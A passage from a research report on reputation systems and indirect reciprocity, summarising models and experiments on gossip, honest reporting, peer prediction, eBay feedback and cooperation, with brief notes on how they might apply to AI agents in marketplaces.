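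But stability doesn't guarantee much cooperation. The next table shows solutions to the model's equations for a population of discriminators, with b = 5 and the same error rates. In each row, the two kinds of gossip are equivalent.

| Rounds of peer gossip among 100 agents | Chance of consulting a single source | Good opinions under stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 12 | 34% | 56% |
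| 40 | 57% | 70% |
| 100 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 96% |

For discriminators, the last column is also roughly the rate of cooperation. Twelve rounds are just enough for stability, but donors still refuse almost half of all recipients.

The first two columns also scale differently with population. The number of peer rounds grows in proportion to the population, so 10,000 agents would need about 1,200 rounds to reach the threshold. The required chance of consulting a single source stays at about a third for any large population. This is a strong argument for a registry, provided that agents use it. Peer gossip is slow here because players only swap verdicts. News spreads much faster in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, where players pass on everything they have heard.

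Several registries, each with its own following, may not be enough to sustain cooperation. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) divides a population into groups whose members share their opinions only with each other. Adding groups can destroy cooperation under stern judging and shunning, but under simple standing, discriminators resist defectors regardless of the number of groups. The formula above gives rough limits if we replace Q² with 1/K, the probability that two random agents belong to the same group when there are K groups of equal size. With 2% errors, stern judging then survives with at most three groups when b/c is 2 and at most eight when b/c is 5. Cooperation can survive more division when agents deal mostly with members of their own group, because donors and observers then share opinions more often.

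Giving all agents the same initial list of who is good doesn't help much. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) prove in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* that, under each of the five most studied rules, the shares of players in good standing settle at a single set of values for a given mix of strategies, whatever reputations they start with. This is true of both public and private reputations. A stern-judging population that starts in full agreement therefore still ends up with half its opinions bad if its members then judge alone. To prevent this, agents have to keep comparing opinions for as long as they judge.

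### Agreeing on a falsehood

Gossip of this kind makes opinions more alike without making them more accurate. Suppose 30 of 100 agents have misread an honest translator's work and consider the translator bad. If everyone keeps copying random peers, one opinion eventually takes over, and each opinion's chance of doing so equals its initial share, so there is a 30% chance that all 100 agents end up considering the translator bad. Kawakatsu and colleagues accordingly find that gossip leaves the average reputations of unconditional helpers and of defectors unchanged. A single source has the same limitation, because everyone who consults it also adopts its mistakes.

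Gossip can still support cooperation, because a mistake that all agents share does less damage than one that only some of them make. If all 100 agents wrongly consider the translator bad, they all see refusing to deal with it as justified, so nobody loses a good reputation by refusing, and only the translator is harmed. If only 30 agents consider it bad, the other 70 may condemn them for refusing it, and the quarrel spreads as it did among A, B, C and D. A registry can therefore sustain cooperation in a marketplace even when it is quite wrong about particular agents, and the overall cooperation rate won't reveal those errors.

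Gossip can also be biased, so that opinions tend to improve or worsen as they are passed on. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that this bias can help or hinder cooperation, depending on its direction and size. A bias towards praise may help when most agents deserve a good reputation, because it brings dissenters into line with the majority and so prevents some quarrels. But it also gives some defectors a good reputation. If the bias is so strong that everyone considers everyone good, agents agree completely but have no reason to behave well.

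Agents have to pool evidence for their judgments to become more accurate as well as more alike. Suppose five agents watch the same act, each with an independent 10% chance of misreading it. If they all copy one member of the group, they will agree but be wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote also produces agreement, and lowers the error rate to less than 1%. This gain depends on the agents' errors being independent, so five agents that heard the story from the same source, or that run on the same model and misread the same things, provide much less evidence than five separate witnesses.

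### Learning agents that average their opinions

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, tested a form of pooling with reinforcement learning agents rather than language models. Each agent starts without a strategy and learns separately, by trial and error, which actions bring rewards.

Every agent holds an opinion between −1 and 1 of every other agent. When agent i sees agent j do something good or bad, it moves its opinion towards +1 or −1:

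new opinion = α · old opinion + (1 − α) · signal.

For example, if α were 0.9, an agent with an opinion of 0.4 would lower it to 0.26 after seeing one bad act. Agent i then replaces its opinion of j with the average opinion of j among all agents within a distance ρ, including itself. If i holds 0.8 and its two neighbours hold 0.6 and −0.2, i's new opinion is 0.4. This is the averaging rule of DeGroot (1974), a standard model of how opinions spread.

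The distance ρ sets how far agents share their opinions. At ρ = 0 they rely on what they saw themselves, at intermediate values they share opinions locally, and when ρ is infinite everyone shares with everyone. Because agents move around or change groups, their neighbours keep changing.

The experiments' results depend partly on how agents are rewarded. In each round, an agent's reward is its payoff from the game plus its current reputation, which is the average of the whole population's recent opinions of it. Agents therefore gain from a good reputation even if nobody treats them better for having one. The population's opinions also enter the reward when ρ = 0, so that setting isn't fully private.

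In the first experiment, 15 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent always scores higher by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. They played in random groups of five, redrawn each round, for 1,000 rounds per episode. A cooperator gave a bad mark to any agent that defected against it, but agents didn't judge mutual defection. Without reputations, the agents learned to defect consistently. With reputations, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether they shared opinions within a distance of 5, within a distance of 10 or with everyone. When they shared with everyone, they learned more slowly and results varied more between runs.

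The size of the reputation reward may explain much of this. With these payoffs, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 per round whatever the others do, but raising its reputation from −1 to 1 earns it 2 per round. An agent can therefore learn to cooperate even if others would never refuse to help it. Wu and Silva suggest that the range also made so little difference because each agent saw four others in every round and soon had first-hand knowledge of most of the population.

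The range mattered more in Harvest, a game where ten agents collect apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster where more remain, and not at all in a patch stripped bare. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game. Taking one of the last two apples in view earned a bad mark, and standing next to one without taking it earned a good mark. Firing at an agent in good standing was bad, but firing at one in bad standing was not judged. The better rules of indirect reciprocity similarly excuse a justified refusal to help.

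Agents without reputations collected about 67 apples each per episode at first, then roughly 50 as they learned to strip the patches. Agents that shared reputations collected more than 110 at all three ranges of sharing. Wider sharing raised the harvest further and made it last longer into the episode. It also made sustainable behaviour more consistent between runs, which fits the idea that pooled opinions depend less on chance than private ones.

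Sharing with everyone produced the highest total harvest but also the most unequal one, and slightly more agents spent time out of play than under the narrower ranges. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone could recognise an agent with a bad reputation, which exposed it to repeated attacks and made it hard for the agent to recover. Local sharing kept most of the gain in sustainability without increasing inequality.

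The judging rules may have made this worse. An agent that saw no apples around it gave a bad mark to every agent in view, including any that had just arrived. Under full sharing, that mark affected everyone's opinion of the newcomer. Agents aimed the beam at those with bad reputations most consistently under full sharing, but those reputations could have been undeserved.

Wu and Silva fixed both the rules of judgement and the averaging to isolate the effect of range. LR2 and COOPER, two earlier learning methods they discuss, instead let agents learn how to judge others. LR2's agents stay in fixed neighbourhoods and don't pass their opinions on. COOPER's agents also learn how much weight to give each neighbour's opinion, which might let them discount a poor source, but the method covers only two-player games and its communication network never changes. Nobody has yet combined learned judgement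 with a changing network. Wu and Silva's agents also always report their opinions truthfully, so the experiments don't show what would happen if an agent could gain by falsely reporting that a competitor is bad.

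## Why would anyone report truthfully?

In most of the models so far, including Wu and Silva's, agents report truthfully because they have no choice. In a marketplace, a client chooses whether to report and what to write, and it may gain or lose from how others then treat the agent it reported on. When a reporter does equally well by lying or telling the truth, as in Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium, even a small incentive to lie is enough to make it lie.

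### Paying to warn strangers

A client with nothing to gain from lying may still not bother to report, because writing a report takes time and most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose writing a warning about a careless translator takes effort worth 0.05 to the client and saves 1,000 clients, itself included, a total of 3. The client's own share of that is only 0.003. Everyone would be better off if everyone reported, but each client does best by reading the others' reports and writing none. This is a free-rider problem, like the one donors face when they decide whether to help.

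*Explaining the evolution of gossip* (Pan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to argue that gossipers become more common because others cooperate with them more than with silent agents. Gossip spreads reputations, so more agents base their decisions on them. This makes a good reputation valuable, and agents earn one by being kind to somebody who will talk about it.

In the running example, a donor gives up 1 to help. If reports are right nine times in ten, helping earns the donor 3.6 when the recipient reports and nothing when the recipient never does. A selfish donor who can tell the two kinds of recipient apart helps only the kind that reports, so being known as a reporter is worth up to 5 per meeting.

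But this rewards agents for talking, whether or not they tell the truth. An agent that slanders anyone who refuses it would get the same good treatment. Dana Nau, one of the paper's authors, told the University of Maryland that gossip is useful "assuming the information is honest".

### Whose side is the reporter on?

Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, work out when honesty pays. A gossiper tells a receiver whether a target is a cooperator or a defector. The receiver believes it and then deals with the target once. The gossiper's own payoff is

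V_r · (receiver's payoff) + V_t · (target's payoff),

where V_r and V_t are its stakes in the other two. A stake is positive if the gossiper gains when that party gains, and negative if it loses. The gossiper should be honest if the truth makes this sum larger than a lie would.

In their helping game, a single round of the donation game, the receiver helps the target if it hears that the target is a cooperator. Honesty about a cooperator then pays if V_t·b > V_r·c, and honesty about a defector pays if V_r·c > V_t·b. These conditions are exact opposites, so a gossiper with fixed stakes gives the same report whatever the target is like:

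- A rival of the target (negative V_t) with no stake in the receiver always calls it a defector.
- An ally of the target always praises it, unless its stake in the receiver is more than five times as large, with b = 5 and c = 1.
- A gossiper that wishes both parties equally well also praises everyone, because the help is worth more to the target than it costs the receiver.

Gossipers have more reason to be honest when the receiver's best choice depends on whether the target will cooperate. Wu and colleagues give the example of the stag hunt, a joint project in which each player does best to work with a cooperator and hold back with a defector. In this game, a gossiper who benefits when the receiver does well and has no stake in the target should always tell the truth. Hiring a translator is similar, since the client wants to pay only if the translator will do the job. A former client that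 wishes other clients well and has no connection to the translator therefore has a reason to be honest.

Reporters may have other reasons to lie. Honest criticism is risky when the target can retaliate with a bad report of its own, and an agent that describes itself has a reason to claim to be good. Competition matters among people too, with lies twice as frequent between competing gossipers in the experiment *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*.

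### When talk carries no information

If a rival posts a bad report whatever the translator did, readers learn nothing from the report and should ignore it. But if readers ignore all reports, nobody gains by writing a true one. Economists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium, and they call messages cheap talk when sending them doesn't itself change the sender's payoff. With cheap talk, a babbling equilibrium always exists, even between parties who want the same thing, just as universal defection is always an equilibrium of the donation game.

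With enough shared interest, a more informative equilibrium also exists. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) calculated how much a sender can convey when its interests differ slightly from the reader's. Suppose a translator's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a friendly reviewer wants readers to overestimate it by 0.1. Exact scores can't work because the reviewer would give a translator of quality 0.6 a score of 0.7, readers would learn to subtract 0.1, and the reviewer would then exaggerate further.

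Two broad grades can work, with "poor" for quality below 0.3 and "good" for anything above. Readers then estimate a poor translator's quality at 0.15 and a good one's at 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. For a translator at exactly 0.3, the reviewer would like readers to believe 0.4. That is halfway between the two estimates, so the reviewer is indifferent between the grades. Below 0.3 it prefers to write "poor", because "good" would make readers' estimate too high even for the reviewer. The grades are honest, but 70% of translators get the top one. If the reviewer wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even two grades fail and reviews carry no information.

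### Listeners who judge the speaker

Agents that hear a report can also protect themselves by considering who is speaking. *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors* (Nakamaru and Kawata, 2004) simulates 39 strategies in a population where random pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each strategy has separate rules for playing, starting rumours and passing them on. Advisors cooperate and start rumours about defectors, while liars defect and spread rumours that they themselves are cooperative.

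Advisors can keep liars out even when the same two players seldom meet twice, but they fail if true rumours seldom reach them and false ones spread quickly. Conditional advisors, who pass on only rumours from players who have cooperated with them, keep liars out even then. Cooperators who rely only on their own experience don't, so cooperation under those conditions needs both rumours and a way to filter them.

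*A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism* (Nakamaru and Seki, 2016) includes various kinds of false information from speakers and assessment by listeners. *The evolution of cooperation when players privately evaluate others' reputations* (Fukuda and Nakamaru) defines 3,456 strategies for the donation game and concentrates on six. Some of its defectors call good players bad and bad players good, and others call everyone good. Both kinds also claim to be good.

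Cooperators who trust gossip over experience can beat defectors who tell the truth, but they lose once liars are present. The agents that then succeed tell the truth about others, put their own experience first, accept gossip only from sources they find credible, and use only the latest report. They can succeed even in conditions where cooperators who ignore gossip lose to most kinds of defector. An AI agent using this strategy would keep its own log of past deals and consult the registry mainly about agents it hasn't met.

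In both models, listeners judge speakers by their record. In *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023), listeners instead try to infer the speaker's motive. The simulation has 200 agents who meet in random pairs for 10,000 rounds and initially cooperate about half the time. After each meeting, they gossip about recent partners. Gossipers with good motives report truthfully, and those with bad motives always report a defection. Listeners identify the motive correctly with a fixed probability and respond in one of two ways.

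With a single reputation, listeners become more willing to cooperate with speakers who seem honest and less willing with those who seem malicious. When gossip is true, cooperation climbs to 100% if listeners usually recognise it as true, but collapses if they usually mistake it for malice. With a double reputation, listeners keep a separate score for each speaker's reliability, which determines how much weight they give the gossip but doesn't affect their willingness to cooperate with the speaker. True gossip then keeps cooperation at its initial level. Malicious gossip does no lasting damage if listeners always recognise it, because they soon stop believing it.

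The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because, under a single reputation, listeners reward speakers for seeming honest even if those speakers defect in the game. This raises cooperation whether or not the gossip helps anyone choose a partner. When everyone spread false accusations and every listener believed them, cooperation still settled at about 35%. The agents also never changed their motives, so the model can't show whether honesty would spread.

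The double reputation, in which a platform scores agents separately as workers and as reviewers, is easier to defend. A competent translator who writes unfair reviews could then lose influence but not work. However, unfair reviews are difficult to recognise. Fonseca and Peters conclude in *Is It Costly to Deceive?* that human listeners are good at detecting gossipers' lies but may not reward honesty.

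### What a selfish agent learns to report

All these models fix how each agent reports. Lin and colleagues, whose method traces how an act leads to later rewards, also let their agent learn what to report. After each donation, the recipient gives the donor a public mark between 0 and 1, and the learner starts without knowing what the marks mean. Its only reward is its payoff from the game, so it has no reason to report accurately unless accuracy raises that payoff. The other agents follow fixed rules, and the learner's reports depended heavily on those rules.

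| The other agents | Does the learner also learn when to help? | Marks it learned to give |
|---|---|---|
| Help in proportion to the recipient's reputation, report honestly | No | Top marks for everyone |
| Simple standing or stern judging | No | Close to what the donor did |
| Simple standing or stern judging | Yes | The same mark for everyone |
| One defector, one who helps more when its own reputation is high | No | High for help, low for defection |
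| One defector, one who helps more when its own and its partner's reputations are high | Yes | High for help, low for defection |
| The same two agents, but each donor meets each recipient only once | Yes | The same mark for everyone |

In the first case, the others' generosity rises with reputation and a donor's act depends on nothing else, so inflating every score brings more help overall. The defector changes this because the learner decides whom to help from the same public marks. Praising the defector would lead the learner to waste help later, but praising the other agent makes that agent more generous. In these cases the learner reported accurately because it expected to deal with the same agents again.

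When each donor met each recipient only once, the learner gave everyone the same mark in all seven runs, though in six of them it still used reputations to decide whom to help. Its payoff fell from 98% to 80% of the benchmark. Lin and colleagues found that changes in the marks had about a fifth as much effect on the learner's reward as before, so it had little to learn from. This suggests that selfish agents may not learn to report honestly among strangers, where reputations matter most, but it doesn't prove that accurate reports had stopped benefiting the learner.

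Larger populations weaken the incentive too. A donor's score averages the marks from all its recipients, so in a group of 30 each recipient supplies only one mark in 29. As the group grows, each report has less effect on how anyone treats the reporter, which is the free-rider problem again. Only one agent learned in these experiments, so the results don't cover the case where all agents learn to report at once.

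### Paying for the truth

A platform could pay for honest reports if it could recognise them. It can't see whether client A was really satisfied with a translator, but it can compare A's report with that of another client, B. Just paying A when the reports agree doesn't work. Suppose past records show that when one client is satisfied, another is satisfied 90% of the time, and when one is dissatisfied, another is still satisfied 60% of the time. A dissatisfied A then has a 60% chance of matching B by lying and only a 40% chance by telling the truth.

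Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a method called peer prediction, which pays A according to how well its report predicts B's. The platform turns A's report into a forecast that B will report satisfaction: 90% if A reports satisfaction, 60% if it doesn't. It then scores the forecast with a rule under which honest forecasts earn the most on average. One such rule pays 1 minus the squared error:

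| A's report | Payment if B reports satisfaction | Payment if B reports dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Dissatisfied | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Suppose A is dissatisfied and B reports honestly. A earns an average of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 by telling the truth and 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.67 by lying. If A is satisfied, A earns an average of 0.91 by telling the truth and 0.82 by lying. In both cases, A earns 0.09 more by being honest. If A could gain 1 by slandering a rival, the platform would have to multiply the payments by a little over 11 to outweigh that gain. It could recover the expense by charging every reviewer a fixed fee, which wouldn't change the incentive to be honest.

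The calculation depends on B being honest. If every other client reports satisfaction regardless of what happened, A earns 0.99 by doing the same and 0.84 by reporting dissatisfaction. Universal praise is therefore also an equilibrium, and clients earn more from it than from universal honesty, which gives them about 0.89 on average. Universal complaint is an equilibrium too, although clients earn less from it.

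*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a peer-prediction scheme in an online experiment. Participants coordinated on uninformative reports under the scheme, while most told the truth without it. Paying for honesty can therefore make reports less informative when reporters had little reason to lie.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a payment scheme that removes the reward for blanket praise. It pays clients for how much their reports on the same job agree, minus how much their reports on unrelated jobs agree. Clients that always write the same thing agree equally in both cases, so they earn nothing. But clients controlled by one operator can still agree on a different lie for each job, and an operator can create such clients by inventing identities.

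### Removing the threat of retaliation

Some reporters would tell the truth without payment if it were safe. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and whoever rated second could see the first rating, so a buyer who complained first risked a bad rating in return. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, found that buyers rated about half of their purchases and that 99.1% of those ratings were positive.

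Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, found that buyers' and sellers' decisions to leave feedback depended on each other. About 70% of each group left feedback. If they had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of deals, but both did in about 64%. Some of this reciprocity was harmless courtesy, but it also gave dissatisfied traders a reason to keep quiet.

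A nearly perfect record can hide a lot of cheating. Suppose one deal in ten goes badly, and 70% of satisfied buyers leave feedback but only 10% of cheated ones do. Then 100 deals produce 63 positive ratings and one negative, so 98% of ratings are positive. In the error model from the start of the report, a seller who cheats then has a 10% chance of getting a bad report, and an honest seller has none. In the running example, this makes the incentive to be honest 0.45, less than half of what honesty costs. About 22% of cheated buyers would have to complain for honesty to pay.

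Bolton and colleagues tested two redesigns in the laboratory. In one, neither side saw the other's rating until both had submitted their own, so nobody could retaliate. The other kept the old ratings but added one that only buyers gave. Both redesigns made feedback more informative and increased trust and the gains from trade. Hiding the ratings also led traders to leave feedback less often, since they could no longer use a rating to prompt one in return.

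eBay chose one-sided ratings. In 2007 it let buyers score sellers from one to five stars on four aspects of a deal, and it showed sellers only averages, so they couldn't tell who had marked them down. In 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings at all. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that buyers became more satisfied after the 2008 change, although sellers didn't leave the market any faster. They concluded that existing sellers had started to behave better.

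One-sided ratings protect only the side that gives them. If only buyers can rate, a seller cannot warn others about a buyer who threatens a bad rating to get a refund. In a marketplace where AI agents both buy and sell, hiding ratings until both sides have submitted them would protect buyers and sellers, but it would also reduce the number of reports.

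## What has reputation sharing done among people?

People have their own rules, unlike agents in a simulation, which follow the modeller's. Experimenters have studied people's rules by having them play the donation game and similar games for real money. People mostly help those who have helped others. But they judge more crudely than the better assessment rules require, and a few words of gossip can sway them even when they can see the facts for themselves.

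### Helping the helpful

Wedekind and Milinski (2000) reported an early test in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*. Milinski (2016) describes the design in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. Eighty Swiss students played under pseudonyms in eight groups of ten. In each of six rounds, every student acted once as donor and once as recipient. Donors saw every choice the recipient had made as a donor, then decided whether to give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4. The students knew that the people they helped could not repay them. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a better record of helping, on average, than those who got nothing.

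This generosity came partly from an expectation that a good reputation would bring later benefits. Later experiments added a public goods game, in which players can pay into a common pot that the experimenters double and divide equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. With four players, each player gets back only 50 cents of every euro they pay in, so a selfish player keeps the money. Milinski and his colleagues had groups of six alternate between this game and the donation game under the same pseudonyms. Contributions to the pot stayed high, and donors gave less often to people who hadn't contributed. After round 16 the experimenters told some groups that only public goods rounds would follow, and contributions in those groups collapsed.

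Another experiment gave each player two names, only one of which would also appear in the donation game. Players contributed much more under that name.

People gave others credit for good deeds that had nothing to do with them. In one experiment, people judged a player's contributions to a different group just as they judged contributions to their own. In another, players who gave publicly to the children's charity UNICEF received more help afterwards, and players gave far less when nobody would find out. Milinski concludes that reputation works like a universal currency. This has a drawback in a marketplace, because a client can learn very little about a translator's skill from the translator's gifts to charity.

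It is less clear that people benefit from helping those who help others. In *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers*, Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) found that people benefited from being generous to strangers only if people could also punish unhelpful strangers.

### Blaming the justified refusal

In theory, image scoring, which counts every refusal to help against the person who refuses, should lose out to standing, which excuses refusing to help a cheat. In 2001, Milinski and three colleagues tested which rule people use. Each of 23 groups had six ordinary players and a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse everyone. The others eventually had to decide whether to help this player, and most refusals would have been justified. If people judged by standing, refusing would not harm the refusers' reputations.

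Other players penalised donors who refused the bad player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors seemed to expect this, because they made up for those refusals by refusing others less often. Giving some groups extra information about whom each recipient had refused made no obvious difference. This part of the test is weak, though, because players in all the groups had watched every interaction and could have remembered the context without help.

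According to Milinski, standing breaks down when information is missing, because one gap in the chain of earlier refusals can make the judgement impossible. Under image scoring, an observer who has missed a couple of acts can still tell that a player with a running score of +15 is helpful. Some newer theoretical work also finds image scoring more workable than its critics had thought.

People may use a rule even if it wouldn't keep them cooperating for long. This experiment lasted 16 rounds, but under image scoring the damage from justified refusals can take dozens of acts per player to build up.

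### When gossip contradicts the record

In these experiments players saw one another's decisions directly. *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008) followed up a 2007 experiment, by the same three researchers and Dirk Semmann, on what happens when players have to rely on comments instead.

In the 2007 experiment, 126 students in Germany and Austria played in groups of nine. A donor could pay €1.25 to give another player €2. After six rounds, each student saw another player's past decisions and wrote a comment of at most 50 characters about them. Later donors could base their decisions only on that comment. Although nobody paid the students to be accurate, they wrote more positive comments about players who had helped more often.

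Some information was lost when people passed it on through comments. When writers and readers rated the same comment from very negative to very positive, the writers' ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in the readers' ratings. Donors who relied on comments treated helpful players worse, and unhelpful players better, than donors who saw the players' decisions directly.

The experimenters then showed donors all six of a recipient's decisions together with a comment they supplied, such as "generous player!" or "nasty miser". They told donors that the comment described those six decisions, so it couldn't add any facts, and they expected donors to ignore it. Without a comment, 62% of donors helped, compared with 75% when the comment was positive and 50% when it was negative. Each student saw the same record both with and without a comment, and 44% of them changed their decision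 between the two. About four in five of those who changed did so in the direction the comment suggested.

Students paid much less attention to who wrote a comment. When a comment about the recipient came with a second one describing its author as generous or uncooperative, the second comment had no measurable effect on helping. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect as strong as that of the comment about the recipient. Ignoring the source may be risky, since agents in simulations do well against liars when they filter reports by source. But the students may have seen no reason to link generosity with honesty, because a stingy person can still be an accurate witness.

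A single false comment has limited effect when people also read several accurate ones. In the 2008 experiment, 132 students in groups of 12 sometimes read three comments about the same recipient, each by a different person. When two comments were negative and one was positive, 32% of donors helped, compared with 71% when two were positive and one was negative. Donors who read only negative comments still helped about half the time, though few students were in this position. Sommerfeld and colleagues suggest that these donors couldn't believe anyone was that bad.

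The paper also reports that a recipient's past helping explained 98% of the variation in donors' responses when donors read three comments, against 61% when they read one comment and 46% when they saw the decisions themselves. Each figure comes from only six group averages, so the figures are weak evidence of how well anyone could predict a single donor's choice. Another limitation, which the paper points out, is that nobody in the experiment had anything to gain by lying.

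### Talk, exclusion and fines

Reports may matter more when people can use them to choose whom they interact with. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) tested this in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* with 216 people in nine sessions of 24. Everyone played three versions of a public goods game for six rounds each. In every round, players in groups of four received 10 points and decided how many to put in the pot. The groups changed after each round so that no two players met twice within a game.

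In the basic version, players could do nothing about a free rider. In the second, each player could send a note about one of their current partners to that person's next group. In the third, after reading the notes, the next group could also exclude someone for a round if two members voted to.

| Version | First-round contribution (out of 10) | Total over six rounds (out of 60) | Trend over the rounds |
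|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | Falling |
| Notes | 6.0 | 29.8 | Falling |
| Notes and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rising |

Contributions already differed between the versions in the first round, before anyone had received a note, so the prospect of being talked about was enough to change behaviour. Notes alone then slowed the decline in contributions but didn't stop it. Feinberg and colleagues suggest one reason is that players who learn that a partner is a free rider, but can't get away from them, protect themselves by contributing less too. The total for the third version understates how much active players gave, because it counts excluded players as contributing zero. In the rounds they played, people gave more than 8 points out of 10.

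Players sent notes more than 80% of the times they could, mostly about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group. The free-rider problem in reporting hardly appeared here, but typing a note took only a few seconds, and the players had to sit through the session anyway.

Exclusion could also reduce earnings, because the experimenters doubled the pot in a group of four but multiplied it by only 1.5 in a group of three. If three members each contribute all 10 points and the fourth contributes nothing, each of the three ends up with 15 points, the same as if they had excluded the fourth. If the fourth would have contributed 6, each of the three would have had 18, so exclusion costs them 3 points each. Excluding a complete free rider therefore costs the others nothing, but excluding a half-hearted or wrongly accused player lowers everyone's earnings. Earnings in the third version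 started out lower than in the other two, but average earnings per player became the highest of the three by round five, and group earnings by round six.

Players who contributed the most in their group were never excluded. Those who came back after an exclusion raised their contributions by 2.9 points on average, compared with 0.3 for everyone else over the same rounds. Some of that difference is probably because the returning players had started low, since a player already giving 9 points has little room to improve.

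A group could also fine its free riders. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared fines with gossip in an online experiment in which 265 Americans played a similar game for four rounds. Some could send notes to others' future partners, some could give up 1 point to take 3 from another player, some could do both and some neither, but nobody could exclude anyone.

Players contributed 7.4 points per round when they could gossip and 6.4 when they couldn't, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The option to punish had no clear overall effect on contributions, although it seemed to be raising them by the last two rounds. Over the four rounds, a player would earn 40 points if nobody contributed and 80 if everyone contributed everything. The effects on earnings were much clearer than those on contributions, with gossip raising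 the average from 56 points to 64 and punishment lowering it from 65 to 55. At least in a game this short, fines took more points from players than they added by raising contributions.

The players then played a trust game with new partners, in which they could neither gossip nor punish. An investor receives 10 points and sends any number of them to a responder. The experimenters triple what the investor sends, and the responder decides how much to give back. Players who had been able to gossip sent 7.9 points as investors and returned 40% of what they received as responders, compared with 6.4 points and 32% for the rest. The effect of gossip seems to have continued after players could no longer gossip, though Wu, Balliet and Van Lange followed it for only two rounds.

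It is hard to say what produced these gains. Being able to communicate tends to make people more cooperative in itself, and players also learned from the notes what others considered acceptable. The comparison also favours gossip because players had to pay to punish but could gossip for free. Gossip and punishment may work better together than this comparison suggests. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, players who could both build reputations and punish used punishment much less, reserved it mostly for free riders, and preferred having both options.

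### Does gossip have to be true?

Fonseca and Peters (2017), in *Will Any Gossip Do?*, used the trust game to test how inaccurate gossip can be and still work. The 360 participants played in anonymous networks of 12, where each pair interacted only once at a time and new partners received messages about how a player had behaved. Players wrote these messages in some conditions, while in others the experimenters deliberately distorted the information.

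Players who wrote their own messages got a fair number of things wrong, largely because they wanted to punish those who had betrayed their trust. These inaccuracies did not reduce trust or trustworthiness. Heavy distortion by the experimenters reduced both, but even then people trusted one another more than when there was no gossip.

The error model from the start of this report can explain the difference. In that model, the outcome depends on the gap between a cheat's and an honest player's chances of getting a bad report. A victim who calls a mildly selfish partner a monster exaggerates, but the report is still correctly negative, so the gap stays the same. Distortion that turns good reports into bad ones, or the reverse, narrows the gap.

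Lies were a sizeable minority of the messages in *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, and competition between gossipers doubled them, but average trust among the 320 participants did not change noticeably. However, investors who dealt with a trustworthy partner earned less if they had acted on a misleading report than if they had acted on the truth. Exaggerated reports also left investors worse off, but only when gossipers were competing. Overall trust can therefore hold up even when some people miss out on good partners.

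Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) point out in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* that most experiments compare gossip with having no information about partners. These experiments show that reputations help, but not that gossip is a good source of them. The two experiments by Sommerfeld and colleagues did compare gossip with direct observation, but got opposite results. In Testori and colleagues' simulation, when agents met at random and decided whether to cooperate based on their partner's record, adding truthful gossip to first-hand experience made no difference to cooperation, and malicious gossip greatly reduced it.

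Most participants also had little to gain by lying. Testori and colleagues cite an experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which 75% of gossip was true, 7% was false and the rest was unclear. Gossip would probably be less accurate in a marketplace where sellers compete for the same clients.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Laboratory players know that someone is studying them, and they seldom have more than a few euros at stake. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted customers to join a programme for preventing blackouts. In a study of 2,413 people, they put sign-up sheets in shared areas of residential buildings. Some sheets asked residents for their name and apartment number, so neighbours could see who had joined, and others asked only for a code. Participation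 was three times as high with the sheets that asked for names, an effect more than four times that of the $25 payment the company had previously offered.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured what a good reputation is worth to its owner. An established dealer with a strong record sold matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, one under his usual name and the other under a new name he had created for the experiment. Buyers were willing to pay more under his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

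A premium of that size deters cheating only if the seller plans to stay in business. Suppose a dealer keeps one buyer's payment, sends nothing, and has to start again under a new name at the lower price. If all his lots sell for about the same amount, the lost premium adds up to the stolen payment after 13 sales. A dealer with hundreds of sales ahead would lose more than he gained, while one about to close his shop would lose almost nothing. This also assumes that one theft destroys his whole reputation.

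In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new sellers with and without negative feedback, and were surprised to find that one or two negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay. If buyers overlook the first few complaints, a new seller can cheat a few times and still get the same prices. Both results come from a single dealer in cheap collectibles, at a time when almost all eBay ratings were positive, so they may not hold for expensive goods or for a market with more critical feedback.

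### What might carry over to AI agents

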